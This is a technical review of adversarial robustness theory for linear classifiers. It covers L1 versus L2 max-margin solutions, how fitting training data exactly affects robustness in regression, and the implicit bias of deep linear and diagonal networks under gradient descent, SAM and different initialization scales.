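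For d = 8,000 and ε = 0.1, keeping the share of inputs the attacker can flip below 10 percent requires the off-signal weights of a unit-length w to have an L1 norm of at most about 1.3. Weights spread over all coordinates have an L1 norm of around 70, so t ≈ 0.1 × 70 = 7 and the attacker can flip practically every input. Ordinary training produces such weights. In experiments by Donhauser and colleagues with n = 1,000, an ordinarily trained classifier reached the maximum possible robust error whenever d exceeded n, and even the best L2 penalty did not help.

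Adversarial training does better, but only if it stops before reaching its limit. Donhauser and colleagues minimized the logistic loss under attack plus a ridge penalty, λ times the squared L2 norm of the weights. As λ shrinks to zero, the solution approaches the L2 max-margin classifier of the enlarged training set, which is also the limit of gradient descent. With d/n = 8 and ε = 0.1, reducing λ well past the point of perfect robust training accuracy substantially raised the error on new inputs, both with and without an attack. Running gradient descent without a penalty for too many steps had the same effect, so stopping early helped too.

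In one version of the experiment, the training attack could also change the first coordinate. An attack of size 0.1 then moves about 8 percent of inputs across the true boundary, which acts like label noise. But the overfitting persisted when the training attack did not change the first coordinate, so this noise does not explain it.

Donhauser and colleagues conjecture that the penalty helps by making the weights sparser. When λ is large, the weights are small and the logistic loss is nearly linear, so training maximizes the average signed output minus ε‖w⊥‖₁. The solution is the average labelled input with soft-thresholding applied to every coordinate except the first. For n = 1,000 and d = 8,000, the average has a first coordinate of about 0.8, and its other coordinates have a typical size of 0.03. A threshold of 0.1 leaves about a dozen of the 7,999 useless coordinates with any weight.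 The robust error is then between 2 and 3 percent by the formula above.

When λ is small, every training input must have a large signed output under attack, including the roughly 80 inputs whose first coordinate is below 0.1 in absolute value. The classifier can only achieve this by using other coordinates. Because inputs in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, it has to fit them almost one by one, which makes the weights dense. Simulations support this account. As λ fell, the smallest signed output under attack rose for weights of fixed length, but the average signed output fell and the L1 norm grew. The robust error closely followed the L1 norm.

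Adding wrong labels can therefore reduce the robust error of a classifier trained without a penalty. When Donhauser and colleagues flipped enough training labels, no classifier could fit the training set under attack, and the classifier they obtained had a lower robust error than the max-margin classifier for the correct labels. They do not recommend flipping labels, because a well-chosen ridge penalty always gave better results.

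They also derive exact limits for both errors as n and d grow in a fixed ratio and ε shrinks like 1/√d. Computing these limits requires solving a small optimization problem numerically, so they observe the penalty's advantage in the computed curves but don't prove it as a general inequality. Simulations with 1,000 inputs closely followed the curves.

Under L2 attacks, the ridge penalty made almost no difference. An L2 attack lowers every signed output by ε‖w‖₂, so it reduces the Euclidean margin of every classifier by the same ε and leaves the L2 max-margin direction unchanged. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, find the same contrast for two Gaussian classes. They derive a threshold for n/d below which the training set is, with high probability, separable under attack. Below it, adversarial training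 against L2 attacks has no effect on accuracy on unperturbed inputs, but training against sup-norm or L1 attacks reduces it. Above the threshold, training against sup-norm attacks first improves this accuracy, then reduces it as the attacks get stronger.

### The L1 max-margin classifier on new inputs

If the L2 norm is the problem, replacing it with the L1 norm might seem to be the solution. Stojanovic, Donhauser and Yang (2022), in *Tight bounds for maximum ℓ1-margin classifiers*, show that the L1 max-margin classifier also overfits, even when the true weights are sparse. Their inputs are again Gaussian, and the true weight vector w* has length 1 and few nonzero entries. If all labels are correct, the error without an attack is, up to logarithmic factors, proportional to

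(‖w*‖₁²/n)^(1/3).

The proven upper and lower bounds match, so this rate can't be improved. Earlier work had established the same rate for arbitrary true weights, so the classifier gains at most a logarithmic factor from sparsity.

At this rate, halving the error takes eight times as many training inputs. Other methods constrain the L1 norm but maximize the average signed output. Their errors shrink like 1/√n, so they need only four times as many inputs. The best possible methods need only about twice as many.

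The cause is the requirement to keep every training input away from the boundary. Among 1,000 Gaussian inputs, the nearest one is typically about 0.001 from the true boundary, so the true classifier has a tiny margin. The L1 max-margin classifier gets a much larger margin, at least of order (n‖w*‖₁)^(−1/3), by adjusting its weights to the few inputs near the boundary, which moves them away from w*. In the one-signal model, no input is near the true boundary, and the L1 max-margin classifier recovers the true weights.

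The classifier does worse with noisy labels. If a constant fraction of the training labels is wrong, its error is proportional to 1/√(log(d/n)). The error goes to zero as d/n grows, even though the classifier fits every wrong label, but raising d/n from 100 to 10,000 reduces it only by a factor of about 1.4. The best methods, which don't fit all the labels, have far lower errors.

These results are for unperturbed inputs. They still matter under attack because an attacker can leave the input unchanged, so the robust error is at least as large as the ordinary error. However, they do not make the L2 solution a better choice for sparse signals. On the Gaussian data above, with d = 8n and a single informative coordinate, the L2 max-margin classifier misclassifies roughly 40 percent of unperturbed inputs. The L1 max-margin classifier improves on this as n grows, but a method that allows small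 or negative signed outputs on some training inputs can do better than either.

### Regression and noisy labels

Fitting the training data exactly can also reduce robustness in regression, where the model predicts a number. Donhauser and colleagues analyse the linear model with the smallest L2 norm that fits all the data. Gradient descent on the squared loss converges to this model when it starts from zero. The data contain no noise, the true weights have length 1, and the attacker makes L2 perturbations that leave the true answer unchanged.

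For d/n = 8 and an attack of size 0.4, their limit formula gives an expected squared error of 1.09 under attack, compared with 1 for a model that always predicts zero. The best ridge penalty brings the error to just under 1, so at this ratio it helps mainly by shrinking the predictions toward zero. For d/n = 2, the penalty reduces the error only from 0.77 to 0.75. Without an attack, the exact fit is best in both cases. The penalty helps under attack because it shrinks the part of the weights perpendicular to the true weights faster than it worsens the rest, and an attack increases the error from the perpendicular part.

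These formulas cover one way of fitting the data. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, ask how robust any exact fit can be. They assume that the true function is smooth, the inputs are spread over a d-dimensional cube, and the observed values contain Gaussian noise. They measure the squared difference between the true value at the original input and the prediction at the worst input within distance r, for the hardest function in the class.

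Without an attack, exact fitting need not increase the error in this setting. An estimator can follow a good smooth curve almost everywhere and jump to the noisy values only in tiny neighbourhoods of the training inputs. New inputs almost never fall into these neighbourhoods, but an attacker can move an input into one. Peng and Yang prove that exact fitting then adds an unavoidable term to the error, equal to the average of the largest squared noise value among the training points within the attacker's reach.

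The size of this term depends on nr^d, which is proportional to the expected number of training points within reach. The term is proportional to nr^d when nr^d is small and grows like log(nr^d) when it is large, because more points within reach make an extreme noise value more likely. For a fixed attack size, additional data can therefore make an exact fit less robust, and eventually worse than always predicting zero. Peng and Yang call this effect the curse of sample size. To avoid it, an estimator must be allowed to miss the observed values by an amount of order √(log n), roughly the size of the largest noise value in the data.

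The paper's simulations fit the function x³ − x on the interval from −2 to 2, using 80 training points and noise of variance 0.5. The table shows the median error over 100 runs.

| Method | No attack | Attack of size 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local polynomial, no exact fit | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same, adjusted to fit within 0.91 | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Same, adjusted to fit within 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
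| Local polynomial with a singular kernel, exact fit | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour, exact fit | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Two-layer neural network of smallest norm, exact fit | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The adjusted versions differ from the unadjusted polynomial only at the 80 training inputs, so they have the same error without an attack. An attack of size 0.05 can typically reach two training points, which is enough to make the error of the version that fits within 0.3 three times that of the unadjusted polynomial.

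This mechanism requires noisy observations, unlike the overfitting that Donhauser and colleagues found, and it does not depend on which norm the training method favours. It also weakens quickly as the dimension rises, because training points become too sparse for the attacker to reach. If images with 3,072 colour values were spread evenly over the cube of possible values, the chance that a given training image lies within 8/255 of a new one in the sup norm would be about 10⁻³⁷⁰⁰. Real images are concentrated in a small part of the cube, contrary to the theorem's assumption of evenly spread inputs, so the theorem does not settle how much fitting noisy labels contributes to the fragility of image classifiers.

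## Depth in linear networks and the norm that training minimizes

Coordinate descent, an L1 penalty and adversarial training can all recover sup-norm margin that the L2 solution gives up, but each changes the update rule or the loss. Another option is to keep both and change only how the classifier stores its weights. A linear network computes its weight vector w as a product of several layers of trained parameters. Its output is still w·x, so it can represent the same classifiers. But gradient descent updates the parameters rather than w, and favors solutions with small parameters. How the layers connect determines which weight vectors can be produced by small parameters.

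### Fully connected layers

In a fully connected linear network with L layers, every layer is a matrix and w is the product W_L ⋯ W₁. Many different matrices give the same w. To find the smallest, let ‖W_k‖ be the square root of the sum of the squared entries of layer k. A product of matrices is never larger than the product of their sizes, and an arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean, so

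‖W₁‖² + … + ‖W_L‖² ≥ L(‖W₁‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖)^(2/L) ≥ L‖w‖₂^(2/L).

A two-layer network attains this bound if W₁ has a single nonzero row, w/√‖w‖₂, and W₂ has a single nonzero entry, √‖w‖₂, in the matching position. Deeper networks attain it similarly, with layers of equal norm that each output only along the direction the next layer uses.

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) show in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* that an L-layer fully connected linear network computing the classifier w has a sum of squared weights of at least L‖w‖₂^(2/L). This minimum grows with ‖w‖₂ for every L, so among networks whose signed outputs are all at least 1, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights computes the L2 max-margin classifier.

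Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, proved that training approaches this classifier. They mainly study gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. Gradient flow never changes the matrix

W_{k+1}ᵀW_{k+1} − W_kW_kᵀ.

As the weights grow without bound, this fixed difference becomes negligible, so neighbouring layers end up with nearly the same singular values, along matching directions. The last layer is a single row, so it has only one nonzero singular value. Every other layer therefore approaches a rank-one matrix, whose outputs are all multiples of one vector.

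The loss goes to zero if the starting point has a nonzero gradient and a loss no higher than that of the all-zero classifier. The proof of convergence to the L2 max-margin direction also requires the logistic or exponential loss and support vectors that span the same space as the whole data set, and it excludes a negligible set of data sets. Similar results hold for gradient descent on the logistic loss with suitably decreasing step sizes. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) adds that the parameters themselves converge in direction to a global optimum of the problem of minimizing their norm.

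A fully connected linear network of any depth therefore has the same weakness as a single layer. On the worst data point with 784 coordinates, both retain 7 percent of the attainable sup-norm margin in the limit.

### One product per coordinate

A diagonal linear network has no connections between coordinates. Each weight is the product of L parameters, one per layer, that act on that coordinate alone. With two layers, w_j = a_j b_j. Since (|a_j| − |b_j|)² is never negative,

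a_j² + b_j² ≥ 2|a_j b_j| = 2|w_j|,

with equality when the two parameters have the same absolute value. Adding up the coordinates, the smallest total of squared parameters that gives the weights w is 2‖w‖₁. Small parameters now mean weights with a small L1 norm, and at fixed signed outputs that means a large sup-norm margin. The variant in the simulations by Tsilivis and colleagues, w_j = a_j² − b_j², leads to the same norm, because a_j² + b_j² is at least |w_j| and equals it when one of the two parameters is zero.

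The same identity applies to explicit penalties. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2026) cites a proof that an L2 penalty on two factors has the same local minima as an L1 penalty on their product.

For L layers, the inequality between the means gives a total of at least L|w_j|^(2/L) for coordinate j. Gunasekar and colleagues obtain the penalty

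L(|w₁|^(2/L) + … + |w_d|^(2/L)).

The fully connected network has the penalty L(w₁² + … + w_d²)^(1/L), which takes the root after adding up the coordinates. In the diagonal network every coordinate has its own root, and since a root shrinks small numbers the least, many tiny weights become expensive. (In convolutional linear networks with full-width filters, the diagonal penalty applies to the Fourier coefficients of w, so it favors few frequencies rather than few pixels.)

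For the one-signal model with 100 training points, the table gives the smallest sum of squared parameters with which each network can represent each of the two max-margin classifiers.

| Network | L2 max-margin classifier | L1 max-margin classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One layer | 0.2 | 1 |
| Two layers, fully connected | 0.9 | 2 |
| Three layers, fully connected | 1.8 | 3 |
| Two layers, diagonal | 64 | 2 |
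| Three layers, diagonal | about 600 | 3 |

### When more layers reduce the margin

The signal in that model is in a single coordinate, and the weights (1, 0, …, 0) minimize the diagonal penalty at every depth of two or more layers. No classifier has a sup-norm margin above 1, so every w with signed outputs of at least 1 has an L1 norm of at least 1. For exponents p below 1, the sum of |w_j|^p is at least ‖w‖₁^p, with equality only when one weight is nonzero.

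Using more than two layers can reduce robustness to sup-norm perturbations when the L1 solution needs several coordinates. An example is a dataset with two labelled points, (1, 0, t) and (0, 1, t), where t = 0.45. Each of the first two coordinates is nonzero for only one point, while the weaker third coordinate is nonzero for both.

The midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 0.45), is the shortest vector in the convex hull and gives the L2 solution. None of its coordinates exceeds 0.5, so no classifier has a sup-norm margin above 0.5, and the weights (1, 1, 0) attain that margin. The following table compares these two classifiers with one that uses only the third coordinate, all scaled so that their smallest signed output is 1.

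| Weights | Sum of squares (one layer) | Sum of absolute values (two layers) | Sum of powers 2/3 (three layers) | Sup-norm margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.71, 0.71, 0.64) | **1.42** | 2.06 | 2.34 | 0.484 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | **2** | 2 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 2.22) | 4.94 | 2.22 | **1.70** | 0.45 |

The bold entries are the smallest values that any separating classifier can reach. The three-layer penalty is concave as long as no weight changes sign, so only corners of the feasible region, shown in the last two rows, can minimize it. The classifier with the smallest three-layer penalty has a smaller sup-norm margin than even the L2 solution.

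The exponent 2/3 penalizes one large weight less than two moderate ones, even when the large weight is on a weak coordinate. With L layers, using the third coordinate alone gives the smaller penalty whenever t exceeds 2^(−L/2), which is 0.35 for three layers and 0.03 for ten. The best margin remains 0.5, so at ten layers the minimizer's margin can be almost 94 percent smaller than the best.

The number k of nonzero weights in the L1 solution limits the loss. Let v be that solution, let w minimize the L-layer penalty, and let p = 2/L. Then

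‖w‖₁^p ≤ Σ|w_j|^p ≤ Σ|v_j|^p ≤ k^(1−p) ‖v‖₁^p,

so the sup-norm margin of w is at least k^(1−L/2) times the best margin. With 100 points that each have a coordinate of their own and share one coordinate of size t = 0.0011, three layers come close to this bound. The best margin is 0.01, and the L2 solution is within about 0.1 percent of it. The minimizer of the three-layer penalty uses only the shared coordinate and has a margin of 0.0011.

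### Where gradient descent ends up in the example

Gradient descent need not find the minimizer of the three-layer penalty, because the penalty isn't convex. The solution (1, 1, 0) is also stationary. Gunasekar and colleagues' condition for exponents below 1 requires nonnegative multipliers α_n such that Σ α_n z_n equals the slope of the penalty in every coordinate with a nonzero weight, and it doesn't constrain the other coordinates. At (1, 1, 0) the slope is 2/3 in the first two coordinates, and two multipliers of 2/3 satisfy the condition.

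This solution is a local minimum. Along the path (1 − 0.45s, 1 − 0.45s, s) toward (0, 0, 2.22), the penalty rises from 2 to 2.35 before falling to 1.70. It rises at first because the slope of s^(2/3) is infinite at s = 0.

The starting values determine which minimum training approaches. Suppose that all three layers start with the same positive values u_j, and that u₁ = u₂. Gradient flow keeps the layers equal, so w_j = u_j³. With the exponential loss, both points always have the same signed output and therefore the same influence r on the updates. The parameters then follow

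du₁/dt = r u₁² and du₃/dt = 0.9 r u₃²,

where 0.9 is the third coordinate's total over the two points. Let R be the sum (the integral) of r over training so far. The solution is

1/u₁ = 1/u₁(0) − R and 1/u₃ = 1/u₃(0) − 0.9R.

If all parameters start equal, u₁ and u₂ diverge first. By then u₃ has grown only tenfold, and the classifier's direction approaches (1, 1, 0), which has the largest possible margin. If u₃ starts more than 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 times as large as the others, it diverges first and the margin ends at 0.45. At exactly that ratio, the three weights keep their proportions and approach (0.62, 0.62, 0.85), a KKT point with a margin of 0.48 that is not a local minimum.

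A difference of 11 percent is common with random starting values. With ten layers, a difference of 1.3 percent is enough. But in the 100-point example with three layers, the shared coordinate would have to start about nine times as large as the others.

With two layers, the parameters instead grow exponentially, with u₁ proportional to e^R and u₃ to e^(0.9R). R now increases without limit, so any initial advantage of the third coordinate eventually becomes negligible, and training approaches (1, 1, 0) from every positive start with u₁ = u₂. With three or more layers, R approaches a finite limit, so the initial advantage never becomes negligible.

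Exponential growth also explains the L1 limit on general data. The exponent of u_j is the accumulated gradient for coordinate j, which is the jth coordinate of a sum of labelled points with nonnegative coefficients. The coordinates where this sum is largest in absolute value outgrow all the others, and the L1 optimality conditions allow weight only on such coordinates. This explanation is heuristic because it assumes that the proportions of the coefficients converge.

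### Global optimum or KKT point

The general theorem on training multilayer networks guarantees only a KKT point. As Vardi and colleagues restate it from earlier work by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky, it covers every homogeneous linear or ReLU network (its output is multiplied by c^L when all its parameters are multiplied by c). Once gradient flow has a low enough loss to classify every training point correctly, the parameters converge in direction to a KKT point of the problem

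minimize the L2 norm of all parameters, subject to signed outputs of at least 1.

Gunasekar and colleagues prove a similar result for gradient descent on linear networks, but they assume that the loss goes to zero and that the parameters and gradients converge in direction. They also warn that the optimization problem over the parameters and the corresponding problem over w have the same global optima but not the same stationary points.

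In a diagonal network, a coordinate whose parameters are zero in every layer meets the KKT conditions, even if using it would help. Vardi and colleagues use this in a counterexample with a single input, (1, 2), labelled +1. Both layers of a two-layer network start at (1, 0). The derivative with respect to each second-coordinate parameter is proportional to the other, so both stay at zero and training converges to the weights (1, 0). This classifier has a sup-norm margin of 1, while (0, 1) has a margin of 2. It isn't a local optimum either, because the weights (1 − ε, ε/2) give the same output with smaller parameters. If the input is (1, 100) instead, the margin of (1, 0) is 100 times smaller than that of (0, 1).

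The counterexample requires a start at exactly zero. Vardi and colleagues also prove that if no hidden neuron of a two-layer diagonal network has zero weight in the limiting direction, the KKT point is a global optimum and its classifier is an L1 max-margin classifier. They consider this assumption reasonable because trained networks in practice often have no zero-weight neurons, but it is restrictive for diagonal networks. At a KKT point the two parameters of a coordinate have equal absolute value, so the assumption holds only if every weight in w is nonzero. This excludes sparse limits such as (1, 1, 0) in the example or (1, 0, …, 0) in the one-signal model, where the L1 solution gains the most.

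With three or more layers, the assumption is not enough. If the input is (1, 1) and every parameter starts at 1, symmetry keeps the two weights equal throughout training. The limit is a KKT point, but increasing one weight and decreasing the other reduces the parameter norm. The sup-norm margin is 1 either way, so a better optimum would not improve robustness in this case. For linear networks of any depth, Vardi and colleagues still prove that each layer is optimal when the others are fixed, so any improvement must change at least two layers at once.

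Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, prove convergence to the L1 solution, even with more than two layers. Each weight in their network is a difference of two L-th powers, and all parameters start at the same value, α. The result holds in the limit as α grows, provided that training continues to a loss that shrinks fast enough relative to α. The theorem also requires stable support vectors, meaning that any training point that ends up beyond the margin must stay clearly beyond it from an early stage on. The three-coordinate example meets this condition because both points are always support vectors. The theorem therefore gives the same limit, (1, 1, 0), as the calculation for equal starting values.

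Convergence to the L1 solution in three-layer networks seems to conflict with a penalty whose exponent is 2/3. Moroshko and colleagues resolve this by noting that whenever their condition holds, the L1 solution must also be a stationary point of the 2/3 penalty. On many data sets it is not a stationary point, so the condition fails. In simulations of three-layer networks on such data, the classifier first stayed close to the path toward the L1 solution and then turned toward the minimizer of the 2/3 penalty.

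Moroshko and colleagues also trained three-layer networks on two data sets with ten coordinates. On ten points with uniformly random coordinates, the 2/3 penalty had many local minima, and networks with different starting values converged to different ones. The other data set had four points, each with a first coordinate of 1 and random noise between 0 and 0.5 in the other nine. On this data set, the L1 solution also minimized the 2/3 penalty, and networks with large starting values converged to it. They take this as a sign that training tends to find the global optimum on sparse data, though one small data set is limited evidence.

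### Adam and sharpness-aware minimization

The diagonal network favors a large sup-norm margin only because gradient descent keeps the L2 norm of the parameters small. Adam, without its small constant, instead favors parameters whose largest absolute value is small. If no parameter exceeds c in absolute value, no weight of an L-layer diagonal network exceeds c^L, so the smallest possible value of the largest parameter is ‖w‖∞^(1/L). By this measure, Adam favors a large L1-attack margin at every depth. Jacobs and colleagues argue that this margin does not capture all the effects of the parameterization. They analyze the path of sign gradient descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam, and find that depth affects how sparse the weights become.

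Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and co-workers introduced in 2020, looks for parameters whose neighbours also have low loss. Each step moves the parameters a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original parameters. The usual version measures the distance in the L2 norm. A sup-norm version shifts each parameter by ρ in the direction given by the sign of its gradient.

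*Minor First, Major Last* (Moon, Si and Yun, 2026) shows that, for a single layer, both versions of SAM in continuous time converge to the L2 max-margin direction, the same limit as gradient descent. This holds for almost every separable data set, any ρ and any starting point. Protecting against changes in the weights therefore does not, by itself, move a linear classifier toward larger sup-norm margins.

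For two-layer diagonal networks, the L2 version converges to the L1 max-margin direction, provided that the two layers start equal, the loss goes to zero, and the classifier's direction converges. Since ρ can be zero, the result also covers ordinary gradient flow, including cases where the limit is sparse. The result also requires nonzero starting values, though its statement omits this condition. Without it, a coordinate that starts at zero in both layers stays at zero, as in the counterexample by Vardi and colleagues.

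The assumption that the loss vanishes can fail. Moon and colleagues analyse a single input μ with positive coordinates, labelled +1, and a network whose parameters all start at α. If α is below ρμ₁/(√2‖μ‖₂), where μ₁ is the smallest coordinate, all weights shrink to zero. For the input (1, 2) and ρ = 1, this happens when α is below about 0.32.

At somewhat larger starting values, the network relies on the weak coordinates first. Up to a factor common to all coordinates, weight j grows at the rate

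2μ_j(1 − ρμ_j/n),

where n is √2 times the length of the vector with entries μ_j u_j. While n is small, the term in brackets holds back strong coordinates the most. For the input (1, 2) with ρ = 1 and α = 0.8, n starts at 2.5, and the growth rates are 1.2 for the weak coordinate and 0.8 for the strong one. The strong coordinate grows faster once n exceeds 3. In a run with the input (4, 5, 6, 7, 8), ρ = 1 and α = 0.4, each coordinate in turn had the largest weight, from the weakest to the strongest. Moon and colleagues derive a lower bound on how far a weaker coordinate's weight can exceed the strongest one's in this phase, and it often comes out above ten. A network that stops training then has a smaller sup-norm margin than the limit predicts.

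The sup-norm version can change even the limit of training. With two layers, the weight of any coordinate whose parameters start below ρ shrinks to zero, and the weight vector then concentrates on the strongest remaining coordinate. For the input (1, 2), if the parameters start above ρ in the first coordinate and below ρ in the second, training leads to the weights (1, 0) and a margin of 1. Gradient descent from the same start reaches a margin of 2.

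With more layers, among the coordinates whose starting value α_j is above ρ, the one with the largest μ_j(α_j − ρ)^(L−2) wins. Setting ρ to zero gives the rule for gradient flow, so with three layers and the input (1, 2), the weaker coordinate wins if its starting value is more than twice the other's. A positive ρ enlarges the set of starting values from which a weaker coordinate wins.

Moon and colleagues also trained convolutional networks on MNIST and used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect the output. In the network trained with SAM, the highlighted regions included more of the faint background around the digits than in the network trained by gradient descent. This matches the early preference for weak coordinates, but it does not measure robustness.

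## Initialization scale and training time in diagonal networks

A two-layer diagonal network converges to the L1 solution as training time goes to infinity. How close a finite run gets depends on the size of the starting parameters and, with the exponential loss, on how far training reduces the loss. Large starting parameters can keep the network near the L2 solution, which has a small sup-norm margin, for any realistic length of training.

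### Lazy and rich training

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analyse a network with weights w_j = a_j² − b_j², where every a_j and b_j starts at α. The squares cancel, so all weights start at zero however large α is.

Let s_j be the negative derivative of the loss with respect to w_j. Gradient flow then gives

da_j/dt = 2a_j s_j and db_j/dt = −2b_j s_j.

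The product a_j b_j never changes, so it stays at α². Since (a_j² + b_j²)² equals w_j² + 4a_j²b_j², the weights follow

dw_j/dt = 4(a_j² + b_j²) s_j = 4√(w_j² + 4α⁴) s_j.

The square root acts like a separate step size for each coordinate. While every |w_j| is much smaller than 2α², the square root is about 2α² for all coordinates, so the network trains like a single layer, which moves toward the L2 solution. Once |w_j| is much larger than 2α², the square root is about |w_j|, so coordinates with large weights grow fastest, which favors the L1 solution.

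When α is large, the parameters barely move relative to their starting values. Starting from α = 10, a_j only has to rise to 10.005 and b_j to fall to 9.995 to produce a weight of 0.2. This is called lazy training, or the kernel regime. Starting from α = 0.01, a_j has to grow about 45-fold, to 0.447, to produce the same weight. Training in which the parameters move this far relative to their start is called rich.

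Lazy training also occurs outside diagonal networks. According to Woodworth and colleagues, Chizat and co-workers showed that, under technical conditions, any homogeneous network trains lazily if its initial parameters are large enough. The network then behaves like a linear model whose fixed features are the derivatives of its output with respect to the parameters at initialization.

### The function that the limit minimizes

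Woodworth and colleagues use the squared loss, the sum of (w·x_n − y_n)² over the training points. If there are more coordinates than training points, many weight vectors usually fit the data exactly. Integrating the equation for w_j gives

w_j = 2α² sinh(4S_j),

where S_j is the integral of s_j over training. The vector of all s_j is always a combination of training inputs, so the vector of all S_j is one too. Woodworth and colleagues prove that if training reaches an exact fit, it reaches the one that minimizes

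Q_α(w) = α² Σ q(w_j/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

The slope of Q_α in coordinate j is arcsinh(w_j/(2α²)), which equals 4S_j. The vector of slopes is therefore a linear combination of the training inputs. Because Q_α is convex, any exact fit that meets this condition minimizes Q_α among all exact fits.

When |z| is small, q(z) is close to z²/4, so for large α the function is approximately proportional to the squared L2 norm. When |z| is large, q(z) is close to |z|(log|z| − 1), which is nearly linear, so for small α the function is almost proportional to the L1 norm.

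To apply this to the one-signal data with 100 training points, we train the network to output the labels +1 and −1. An exact fit has a signed output of 1 at every training point, so its sup-norm margin is 1/‖w‖₁. If all points contribute equally, S_j is proportional to coordinate j of the average labelled point, and we choose the one remaining constant so that the average signed output is 1. The results are approximate, like the earlier ones for these data.

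| Starting scale α | Weight on the signal | L1 norm | Sup-norm margin | Sup-norm change that flips a typical new input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.20 | 32 | 0.031 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 14 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.3 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.004 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

At α = 1 the network is practically the L2 solution. Reducing α by a factor of 100 recovers most of the attainable margin.

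Woodworth and colleagues show that gradient descent on a single layer picks the exact fit whose parameters are nearest to their starting values in L2 distance, but that this is not true for the diagonal network. The nearest-parameters rule has the same limits as Q_α for large and small α, but it approaches the L1 norm at a polynomial rate in α, while Q_α needs an exponentially small α to approximate the L1 norm for all weight vectors at once.

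### How small the start has to be

Woodworth and colleagues also give values of α that guarantee a nearly minimal norm on a given data set. For the one-signal data, α above about 4.5 guarantees a squared L2 norm within 10 percent of the smallest possible. Their theorem guarantees an L1 norm within 10 percent of the smallest only for α below e^(−100,000). By the calculation above, α = 0.006 is nearly enough, so this condition is far stricter than necessary for these data.

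Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, found how fast the trained solution approaches the L1 solution as the initialization scale α shrinks, when the L1 solution is unique. Any other exact fit puts weight on coordinates that the L1 solution leaves at zero, and may need less weight on the remaining coordinates. Let ρ be the largest possible saving per unit of added weight. ρ is always below 1, since otherwise the L1 solution would not be the unique minimum. For two-layer networks, the distance to the L1 solution shrinks in proportion to α^(2(1−ρ)), and matching lower bounds show that this rate can't be improved.

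In the one-signal data, ρ is at most about 0.08, because no noise coordinate of the average labelled point is larger than that. The rate is therefore close to α². The excess L1 norm falls from 0.29 at α = 0.01 to 0.0044 at α = 0.001, a factor of about 66.

Convergence can be much slower. For a single input (1, 0.9) with target 1, ρ is 0.9 and the distance to the L1 solution shrinks like α^0.2. Even at α = 0.00001, the second coordinate has a weight of about 0.09, compared with zero in the L1 solution. This lowers the sup-norm margin by only about one percent, because each unit of weight on the second coordinate reduces the weight needed on the first by 0.9. The reduction in margin is large only when many such coordinates share the weight.

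Deeper networks approach the L1 solution faster as α shrinks. For three or more layers that all start at α, Woodworth and colleagues show that the squared loss again leads to the L2 solution for large α and to the L1 solution for small α. This small-α limit is the same at every depth, whereas training indefinitely with the exponential loss leads to a stationary point of the penalty with exponent 2/L. Matt and Stöger prove that, with the squared loss and three or more layers, the distance to the L1 solution shrinks like α^L, whatever ρ is. On the one-signal data, if α^L is 0.001 at both depths, the calculation behind the table above gives a sup-norm margin of 0.54 for three layers and 0.32 for two. In Matt and Stöger's simulations with noisy observations, ρ was very close to 1, and the networks with three or more layers had a clear advantage.

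Small starting values also slow training, because the point where all parameters are zero is a saddle point. The gradient vanishes there, so a network that starts nearby takes time to move away. As the initialization scale α shrinks, this delay grows only like log(1/α) with two layers but like 1/α with three. Woodworth and colleagues suggest using the largest α that still generalizes well. In their experiments with deep nonlinear networks, standard initializations were right at the edge of the lazy regime.

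At intermediate α, the network behaves roughly as if it minimized an Lp norm with p between 1 and 2. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Closed-form ℓ_r norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression*, match each α to such a p. For Gaussian inputs, they show that as training points are added, the L1 norm of the exact fit with the smallest Lp norm eventually levels off if p is below 1.5 but keeps growing if p is above 1.5. Diagonal networks followed the same pattern in their experiments. With a large α, more data can therefore make the predictions more sensitive to sup-norm perturbations.

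### Why the exponential loss needs more training

With the squared loss, training ends at a finite weight vector that depends on α. With the exponential loss, the weights grow forever and eventually exceed 2α², however large α is. The network therefore always leaves the lazy regime, and α affects how long training takes to approach the final direction but not which penalty governs it.

The formula w_j = 2α² sinh(4S_j) holds for the exponential loss as well. To compare classifiers, we divide the weights by the smallest signed output γ:

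w_j/γ = 2(α²/γ) sinh(4S_j).

This is the squared-loss formula with α² replaced by α²/γ. Training until the signed outputs reach γ therefore has about the same effect as shrinking the starting parameters by a factor of √γ. At a training loss of ε, the smallest signed output is about log(1/ε), so it grows very slowly as the loss falls.

For L layers, Moroshko and colleagues show that the controlling quantity is

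μ = α^L / log(1/ε).

They let α grow while the final loss ε shrinks. If μ goes to infinity, the classifier approaches the L2 max-margin classifier. If μ approaches a positive constant and the support vectors are stable, it approaches the classifier that minimizes Woodworth's function, with α^L replaced by μ, among classifiers whose signed outputs are at least 1. If μ goes to zero and the support vectors are stable, it approaches the L1 max-margin classifier.

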